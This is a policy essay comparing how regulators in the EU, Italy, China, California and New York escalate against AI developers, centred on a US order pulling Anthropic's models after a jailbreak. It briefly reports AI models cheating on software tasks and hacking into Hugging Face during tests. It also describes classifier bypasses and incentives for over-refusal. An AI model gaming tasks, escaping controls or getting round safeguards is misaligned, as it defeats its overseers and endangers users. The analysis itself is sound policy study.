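The AI Office has so far followed roughly the order that responsive regulation recommends. It has also been slow. Nearly five months after the hacks, the Commission had not decided whether to open a case. Any case could fail, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far, and if they are right, it does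 not cover incidents like these during testing.

The AI Office is also small. In spring 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

The amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), adopted on 8 July, did not move the August date. They mainly gave more time to makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

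### Italy gave the order first

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began its action on ChatGPT with a binding order rather than an informal request. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, had not told people about the collection, and did not check users' ages. Ten days before the order, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority's president signed the order alone because it was urgent, and the full board ratified it afterwards.

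OpenAI could not run a chatbot in Italy without processing Italian users' data, so it blocked the service there. The Italian order worked much like Lutnick's in June 2026, in that the company had to switch off more than officials had restricted.

Talks began within a week. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, and ask users to confirm their age. It met enough of these conditions to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April, four weeks after the block, and promised to add a proper age-checking system later.

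The penalty took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so it cost OpenAI little beyond legal fees. The quick order had led OpenAI to change its product, but the changes were cheap, and the company might have made most of them if the Garante had asked informally.

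The Garante did ask first in its next big case, and it lost very little by doing so because it could issue an order overnight. On 28 January 2025 it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek 20 days to explain what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante restricted DeepSeek's chatbot on 30 January, 18 days before the deadline.

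### China's summons for talks

Chinese regulators often begin with *yuetan*, a summons for talks in which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong and instruct them to fix it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote rules for these meetings in 2015, originally for online news services. At least two officials must attend, and they must tell the company the reason for the meeting beforehand. A company that does not fix the problem faces a warning, a fine, suspension or the loss of its licence, and repeated summonses lead to heavier penalties. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows such meetings over serious security risks.

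A *yuetan* therefore puts more pressure on a company than a phone call from an American official, because the Chinese official has legal authority to hold the meeting and the company knows a penalty may follow. It is still milder than a penalty. The company can challenge a later fine through administrative review or in court, but it is much less clear that it can challenge the meeting itself. Officials often announce that a meeting has taken place, which adds public embarrassment.

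On 31 July 2025, the regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. It told the company to explain the risks and submit evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. No public penalty followed, but over the next two months Chinese officials reportedly discouraged local companies from buying the H20 and told some to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. This moved the pressure from Nvidia to its customers, which had little reason to argue. Security may not have been the only motive, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

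In China, chatbot companies have to register before any summons. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service there that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its model with the regulator. Under an official standard from 2024, companies should test a model on at least 2,000 questions and check that it refuses at least 95% of those on a list of questions it should not answer. The model must also answer nearly every question on another list, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

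Chinese law calls this a filing, not a licence, but a company that has to file cannot lawfully launch until the regulator accepts its submission. Once a service is running, officials can summon its managers, order corrections and finally suspend it. China therefore formally requires approval before launch, which the White House denies doing. But much of what Chinese officials check is political content, so the system's speed and completeness are little evidence of how well it prevents dangerous hacking.

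### California and New York: publish, report, pay

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to disclose safety information without an official request. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, for each new model, a report on its risks and any outside testing.

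Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could plausibly argue that July's hacks did not qualify, although they were serious enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to brief the EU.

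Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, by asking a court for a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. SB 53 does not let the state delay or withdraw a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

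In June 2025, New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

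The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute overriding these laws.

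California and New York have written parts of the enforcement pyramid into law, including the bottom but not the top, so a developer that publishes an honest report on a frightening model has met its main duty and may release the model. Federal officials, customers or a court might still act on the report, and no American law required developers to publish one before California's SB 53.

### One scandal, many regulators

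In the last days of 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women and children to show them in underwear or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is roughly 270,000 images a day, so the speed of each regulator's response mattered a great deal.

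| Authority | First step, January 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| India's technology ministry | 2 January: a formal notice with a 72-hour deadline | X admitted mistakes, removed about 3,500 posts and deleted 600 accounts |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | 3 January: a notice to X, followed by another on 8 January | 11 January: blocked Grok, for 12 days |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 5 January: an urgent request to explain by 9 January | 12 January: opened a formal investigation |
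| European Commission | 8 January: an order to keep documents about Grok | 26 January: opened a formal investigation |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | 10 January: blocked Grok, for about three weeks | 1 February: lifted the block, on conditions |
| California's attorney general | 14 January: opened an investigation | 16 January: sent a letter demanding that xAI stop |

On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users, which ministers in several countries dismissed as inadequate. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers. No regulator had fined the company by then. The change came four days after the first block, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and after two weeks of bad publicity for Musk's companies, so it is unclear which of these prompted it.

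Indonesia and Malaysia were the quickest to block the tool for their residents, and both restored access after X promised more safeguards. Malaysia had asked twice first, which delayed its block by only eight days. The blocks did not help a Malaysian woman whose picture someone in another country had altered, and people could get round them with software that hides a user's location. The British and European investigations were slower, but they examined the company's whole system for preventing such images and could end in large fines. When Reuters journalists tested Grok a few weeks after the fix, it still produced sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, even after they told it that the people shown did not consent.

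Most of these regulators relied on laws about online platforms or illegal images. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because its powers over AI models would not take effect for another seven months. California's attorney general had to rely on other state laws because SB 53 concerns catastrophes. The EU then wrote a rule that, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, Help Net Security reports.

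The table below shows the formal escalation steps in each system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not include a non-binding step because their duties apply automatically.

| | First soft step | First binding step | Power to withdraw a model | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Code of practice and compliance dialogue | Formal request for information | Yes | Yes, to the EU's courts |
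| Italy, data protection law | Questions to the company, but optional | Order to stop processing personal data | Indirectly, as with ChatGPT | Yes, to the Italian courts |
| China | *Yuetan*, for a service already running | Security assessment and filing before launch | Yes, by suspending the service | Yes against penalties, doubtful against a *yuetan* |
| California, SB 53 | None | Duty to publish and report | No | A court decides on any fine |
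| New York, RAISE Act | None | Duty to publish and report, from January 2027 | No | Yes, in the state courts |

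## Does escalation make AI safer?

Officials in Brussels and Beijing can point to a law when they take a model offline, but a legal power to stop a model doesn't guarantee that stopping it prevents harm. The argument that it does rests on four claims:

1. Officials can tell which models are dangerous.
2. Taking a dangerous model offline removes the danger, or delays it long enough to matter.
3. Companies that fear an order take more care beforehand.
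4. These gains exceed the losses, such as defenders going without a good tool.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the main American test so far of whether escalation makes AI safer. Most of the published technical evidence about it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale.

### Could officials tell that Fable 5 was dangerous?

Anthropic built Fable 5 to refuse more than it needed to. According to its announcement of the model's return, the classifiers blocked harmful and ambiguous hacking requests, plus a wide band of probably innocent ones that Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the safety margin, and Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

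The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious Amazon's finding was. Fox Business, which had spoken to administration officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

Katie Moussouris, the security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, described its contents in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for the flaws. The researchers then asked differently and, after several manual steps, had scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris thought any defender should be able to do this. Anthropic added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit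 a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Amazon's examples were therefore easy, but they don't establish the technique's limits. Someone would have to use it on difficult, unknown flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic's announcement describes no such comparison.

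SC Media reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had already got around safeguards in the launch version. Within a few hours, the institute could get single answers about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, it could make the model take several malicious steps in a row, but it never completed a long attack. The institute called these results interim and warned that the times did not measure how strong the safeguards were. Anthropic later classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor, though several malicious steps in a row sounds more serious than that.

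CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Officials have told CAISI not to publish its own evaluations. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

| Who tested | What they found | What interest they had |
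|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A way round the safeguards that exposed some flaws and produced one exploit | Had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but also sells its own models |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Partial bypasses, but no complete long attack | No product to sell, but needs developers' consent to test |
| Anthropic | Other models could do the same, and the new classifier blocks the technique | Wanted the models back on sale |
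| CAISI | Old and new safeguards both very strong, by Anthropic's account | Belongs to the department that issued and lifted the order |

Moussouris read Amazon's report but did not run her own test. She runs a company that helps others manage software flaws and serves on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department.

The UK government says its institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, so officials can't decide which model to take down based on a jailbreak alone. They seem to have also considered capability. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Capability is a sensible criterion, but officials knew roughly how capable Mythos was before the launch, and a source close to Anthropic says they raised no objection then.

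Officials were also looking mainly for hacking ability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR, a nonprofit that tests models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. But officials reportedly limited the model's launch because of cybersecurity.

### How much the repair was worth

The repair, a new classifier, probably works against Amazon's technique. By Anthropic's measurement, it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after 69 tries. But real attempts aren't independent. Anthropic also looks back through usage for signs of misuse, and it says that what slips through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

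The repair may not have made anyone much safer. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, attackers lost little when Fable 5 stopped doing it. The repair was valuable only if Anthropic was wrong to call the jailbreak minor.

The drawbacks are easier to see than the safety benefits. When the new classifier flags a harmless request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement does not give a rate for these false alarms. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos.

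### What the shutdown took from attackers and defenders

Attackers who lose one model can switch to another if an equally good one is available. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, cites a British test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten tries and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview completed it in three. That difference could easily be luck. In the week of the order, Chinese companies also released two strong models whose weights anyone could download.

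In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive objects to a newspaper headline that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, because the headline relied on one narrow benchmark and a Chinese company's claims about its own product. On other benchmarks, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber are well ahead of the rest, especially on long attacks that a model carries out by itself. This helps the case for restricting Mythos 5, but the order did not restrict OpenAI's comparable model.

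Security experts wrote to the government on 14 June to object that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while Chinese open models were only months behind, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Two days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 100. They also argued that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

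These two complaints are in tension. If other models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, defenders could switch to them too, and lost only a small advantage. If Anthropic's models were much better, attackers also lost something by not having them. The experts can resolve this by arguing that defenders have more use for the models than attackers do. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has some evidence of that use. His company's Firefox team fixed, in one release, 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found.

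Patching bugs now takes longer than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so that share would have risen anyway. But 18 days without new reports would make little difference to a project with a long queue of unpatched bugs, while losing a tool that writes and tests patches would slow it down. Moussouris said Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do that work.

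Officials had a reasonable argument for acting fast, since they could restore a model later but could not undo a break-in at a hospital. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to get into the restricted Mythos model. Fortune (2026) relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used Amazon's jailbreak. That would be more serious than the access to Mythos that other reports describe, and would have made a fast response more urgent.

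This justifies a shutdown of a few days better than an 18-day one, because over 18 days testers had time to learn what the technique could do. As a rough estimate, suppose that losing both models cost users $20 million a day, or $360 million in all, and that a serious attack would do $10 billion of damage. The order was then worth it if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than 3.6 percentage points. If the chance was 10% but seven in ten attackers would have used another model, the order lowered it by only three points, which is less than the 3.6 needed.

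### Does fear of an order make companies careful?

Anthropic was already taking care before June. It doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. In 2025, it reported that American and British government testers had found a range of weaknesses in its classifiers, and that its engineers had used the findings to strengthen them. Anthropic had chosen this partnership without being ordered to, so it had an obvious reason to praise it, but it was also admitting to flaws.

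Environmental regulation offers better evidence than one company's record. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for firms that report their own violations and promise to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied which firms kept that promise, using data on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Firms were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Firms with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

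In a summary in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short says that firms that began policing themselves only after the agency threatened them did not improve their compliance. She thinks coercion turns a promise to self-police into a cat-and-mouse game. James Salzman, a law professor who once managed environmental affairs for a manufacturer, agrees that senior managers take self-policing more seriously when it is their own idea, but adds that plenty of evidence shows big penalties improve compliance.

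The agency did not choose at random which firms to threaten, so the threatened firms may have differed in ways not recorded in the data. If the finding applies to AI, Anthropic's June commitments are less promising than they look, since the company made them to end one export order and avoid another. Frequent government testing could partly make up for this weakness. The study also gives officials a reason to test every developer, because firms did better when their competitors were under surveillance too.

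Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats the June order as a recall. American agencies have run product recalls for decades, usually by asking companies to carry them out. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to order recalls of most foods in 2011, but the agency must first let the company act voluntarily. It started the process twice in 2013, and both companies complied. The agency issued its first order in 2018, after a seller of the herbal product kratom refused to recall goods contaminated with salmonella.

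Even with this power, contaminated food could stay on sale for weeks while officials and companies talked. In 2017 the health department's inspector general examined 30 food recalls, chosen from 1,557, and found that companies took an average of 57 days to start one after the agency learned of the hazard. The median was 29 days, so a few very slow cases raised the average.

Car recalls can take longer still when a company refuses. In April 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked ARC Automotive to recall about 67 million airbag inflators, which it had linked to two deaths. ARC refused. The agency held a public meeting that October but still had no final order at the end of 2024. ARC had ample opportunity to contest the evidence, but the inflators stayed in people's cars in the meantime. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted within an afternoon in June, but Anthropic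 had no real chance to contest his decision.

Researchers can at least measure the effect of car recalls. In 2011 the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva combined data on drivers' accidents with recall records for each car model. They estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. Models whose owners were more likely to get the repair also had fewer accidents afterwards.

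Recalling one company's AI model won't stop someone who wants to hack a bank, because they will look for another model. Car recalls improve safety because owners aren't trying to crash their cars. When Takata's airbags turned out to be dangerous, regulators took action against every carmaker that used them. If eight models could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit, the equivalent would have been a rule for all their developers, or no recall.

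### Will anyone report the next flaw?

Amazon's report of the jailbreak led to the shutdown of the best product of a company in which it had invested billions. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and that Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. In the future, partners might report similar flaws only to the developer, or stop looking for them.

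A competitor has the opposite incentive. If a phone call can take a rival's model offline, companies may report weak findings to the government and exaggerate them. At least five other companies called officials before the order, though what each wanted is not public. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that rules that seem arbitrary encourage gaming and selective compliance. Officials could therefore receive more reports after June but learn less from them.

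The order had one good effect on disclosure. Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the shutdown gave the company a strong incentive to do so. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may warn other developers about the same technique. But they aren't paid, and the programme excludes jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons. Most other developers still exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes altogether, so fear of an order has apparently not led many of them to make the same change.

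Moussouris argues that fear of being singled out by officials now gives every American developer a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive. She gives no figures, but the incentive is real, because a jailbreak can lead to an export order, while even many wrongly refused requests lead only to complaints.

### Earlier testing, or models that stay inside

The pressure probably gave American testers some access, through Anthropic's June commitments and OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6. But voluntary testing had been growing since 2024, so the order at most improved an existing system.

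In September, the White House asked Anthropic to keep British testers out of Mythos 5.1, and they lost access. The same testers had found partial bypasses in Fable 5 within hours. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that their earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defences, and that testers who start after release are too late to help the developer fix problems before launch. If American testers miss weaknesses the British would have found, the request made the model less safe.

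A developer can avoid a fight over releasing a model by keeping it internal, which never starts the 30-day clock in the June executive order. Staff could still use the model to write code or build its successor. Keeping it internal would protect the public from jailbreaks, but not from models that misbehave during tests, as OpenAI's did when they hacked into Hugging Face in July.

There is no good public evidence that the June order has caused this. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public when the order arrived, and a company in that position needs products to sell. Long delays seem more likely than permanent secrecy. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggested in June that a government willing to block hacking models might also prohibit other hazards, such as fully automating AI development. To enforce that, officials would have to know what companies were doing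 with unreleased models, but companies that feared an order would have less reason to tell them.

### What one order can't settle

If nobody used Amazon's technique in an attack, that could be because the order prevented one or because there was none to prevent. Bae and Benítez-Silva could compare many recalls and accidents, but the United States has had only one AI shutdown, which covered two models from a company already quarrelling with officials.

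Some of the missing evidence already exists. Anthropic's usage records could show whether anyone used the technique between 9 and 12 June, and OpenAI's could show whether suspicious users turned up there after Fable 5 went offline. CAISI has its test results for the old and new safeguards. An independent laboratory could settle how serious the jailbreak was by testing it on difficult flaws with the old classifier, the new one and no classifier.

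The effects on behaviour will take longer to measure. Someone would need records, starting before June 2026, of how many flaws partners report to each developer, how long partners wait before reporting them, and how many months staff use a model before outsiders test it. Officials could also give testers ten days with some models and 30 with others, then compare how many serious flaws appear after release. With perhaps 20 important models a year, the comparison would take several years to give a clear answer.

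## Is escalation legitimate, and how could it be made so?

People can already judge whether officials used their power properly, though it may take years to learn whether the June order made anyone safer. Legal scholars were arguing about this kind of power well before any official asked an AI company to delay a model.

### The dispute over informal threats

In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu defended informal pressure, such as warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which an agency tells companies what it will do if they continue a practice. An agency that writes a binding rule for a new technology has to guess how the technology will develop, and a rule based on a bad guess can stay in force for years. The agency can drop or change a threat much faster. Wu thought threats suited rapidly changing industries and were much harder to justify in mature ones.

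Frontier AI fits that description well. In 2023 American officials judged models mainly by the computing power used to train them, and by 2026 they worried mostly about hacking ability. A detailed rule from 2023 would probably have measured the wrong thing.

Jerry Brito, a technology policy researcher, replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that threats escape the rule of law. An agency making a rule usually has to publish it, hear comments and defend it in court. If a company obeys a threat, the agency does none of this and may get something its statute would not let it order.

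Wu's argument supports a threat to use a clear legal power much better than a threat to use a doubtful one. A defender of Wu can say that the company is free to refuse, which forces the agency to act openly or back down. This holds only if the agency could lawfully carry out its threat and the company could withstand the consequences of refusing. Neither condition was clearly met in June 2026. The Commerce Department's power to restrict Fable 5 was doubtful, and Anthropic spent 18 days under an export order after it refused.

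An official who knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to threaten the right company. A mistaken threat is easier to withdraw than a mistaken rule, but officials may not discover the mistake if the company complies quietly.

Derek Bambauer, another law professor, went further than Brito in *Against Jawboning* (2015) and argued that informal pressure can be worse than an open order. Bambauer was writing about governments that pressure internet companies to remove other people's content. The public can read an official order, blame someone for it and challenge it, but a company that gives in to private pressure appears to have made its own choice.

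The obvious reply is that officials who can't make informal requests will issue orders instead, and orders are blunter. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 while OpenAI waited, but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 during the export order.

But later events support Bambauer. The June order drew a lawsuit, a letter from members of Congress and a protest by security experts, and it ended within three weeks. The September request about British testers drew no lawsuit, and the White House has apparently not dropped it. People had more reason to fight the order because it did more visible damage, but a binding order is also easier to challenge than an informal request.

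### Five tests

The checks for legitimacy are legal authority, a published standard, stated reasons, equal treatment of rivals and independent review. The table applies them to one soft step and two hard ones.

| Test | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Export order against Anthropic | Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Officials need none to ask, but they do to threaten | Doubtful, and no court ruled on it | Courts disagreed, under two different laws |
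| Published standard | None | None for AI models | Public statutes, which officials had never used this way |
| Reasons | None in public | Calls, then a letter without technical details | A written finding, which Anthropic received in full after it had sued |
| Equal treatment | Unclear, because other requests may be secret | Poor: OpenAI's comparable model stayed available | Disputed: OpenAI reached a deal, but officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models |
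| Independent review | None | None before the order ended | Two courts, after the ban took effect |

The blacklisting did best on review and reasons, but a federal judge found that officials had used it to punish Anthropic's speech. Passing procedural tests doesn't prove that officials had good motives. Still, the judge could examine their motives largely because the law had made them put their reasons in writing. Nobody can examine the motives behind the request to OpenAI in this way.

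A request that a company accepts willingly arguably needs fewer checks than an order. That is reasonable for a safety test, but less so when officials decide which customers get a model early, because those customers' competitors never agreed to the arrangement.

Smaller developers have a similar complaint about the August testing framework. Its key terms include "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that, according to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies that publish their models' weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Others pointed out that staying outside the framework could help companies trying to catch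 up, since they would face fewer hurdles.

It is unclear which companies the framework favours, though the reported security rules may burden small ones more. A company's staff would have limited access to its own model during a review of up to 30 days, which matters more to a start-up with one important model than to Google.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". The administration denies preventing any releases.

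### Attempts to find out

Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner) wrote to the administration on 3 August and called its approach "unpredictable". They asked what standards officials used to judge a model a security risk, what law allowed the export orders, which agencies decided and what a company could do if it disagreed, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

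The senators also warned that unpredictable rules would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that those models' lower prices and the freedom to adapt them mattered more to customers, though he agreed that unpredictability made things worse. A company deserves to know the rules even if none of its customers would leave, so the senators' case for clear rules doesn't depend on this point.

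In August the five senators belonged to the minority party, so their own request was informal. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects them to question the Commerce Department about its export decisions and the independence of its testing centre. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress. More scrutiny could therefore lead some companies to promise less.

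In September a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued in federal court in Washington, accusing the administration of failing to hand over information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Suits like this usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets, so the watchdog could win and still receive heavily blacked-out pages. Those pages might show who approved what and when, but a judge in a records case would not decide whether the reviews themselves were lawful.

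### What the government can fairly say

Some secrecy protects people. If officials had published Amazon's jailbreak on 12 June, anyone could have tried it before Anthropic had a fix. A public hacking benchmark would also show attackers which skills worry the government most. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object.

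Elected officials also have a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the public should accept. If hackers shut down hospitals, a president answers to voters in a way that Dario Amodei does not, and Amodei's company earned money every day that Fable 5 stayed on sale. This is a good reason not to leave the final decision to developers, but a weaker defence of secret requests, since voters can't hold anyone responsible for a decision they never hear about.

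The government is also right that careful procedure takes time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, gives its regulator 180 days to write the first rules. An official who believes an attack is hours away can't wait for public comments. An emergency justifies acting before a hearing, but it doesn't justify postponing the hearing indefinitely.

### Four proposals

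In a piece for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Elly Rostoum asked who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process. Three bills and a draft by Anthropic differ on these questions, and none was law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

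| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| Who can stop a model? | The new regulator | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
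| On what grounds? | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July text | The model lacks approval | Unacceptable danger | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes, in the revised version | Yes | Yes | Not all of them |
| Status in early December | July version sent to committee; revised version announced | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft | Leaked in October, with changes promised |

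Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four others on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. These bills and the JAWBONE Act will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by January, and any successor will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

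Anthropic's draft followed the company's public campaign for regulation. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Just Security reported that the tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That month he also called for the government to have the power to block releases, with safeguards against misuse. Two days after his essay appeared, the government used a power with few safeguards to take Anthropic's models offline.

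### Who decides, and on what evidence

All three bills keep the decision in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who serves as regulator. That official would find it hard to resist a Secretary who wanted a model removed. Trahan told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". But the Commerce Department is already a civilian agency, and that made little difference in June.

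Independent testers could provide some distance from politics. Under the July text, they would need a licence and have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose the licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that this would create a market for expert verifiers and attract former engineers from the AI companies. The risk is that the verifiers will want to work for those companies again.

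Anthropic's draft has weaker protection against evaluators who are friendly to developers. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (reported in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The SAFE AI Act avoids this competition by using government staff. But government staff aren't automatically independent either, as the instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its findings shows.

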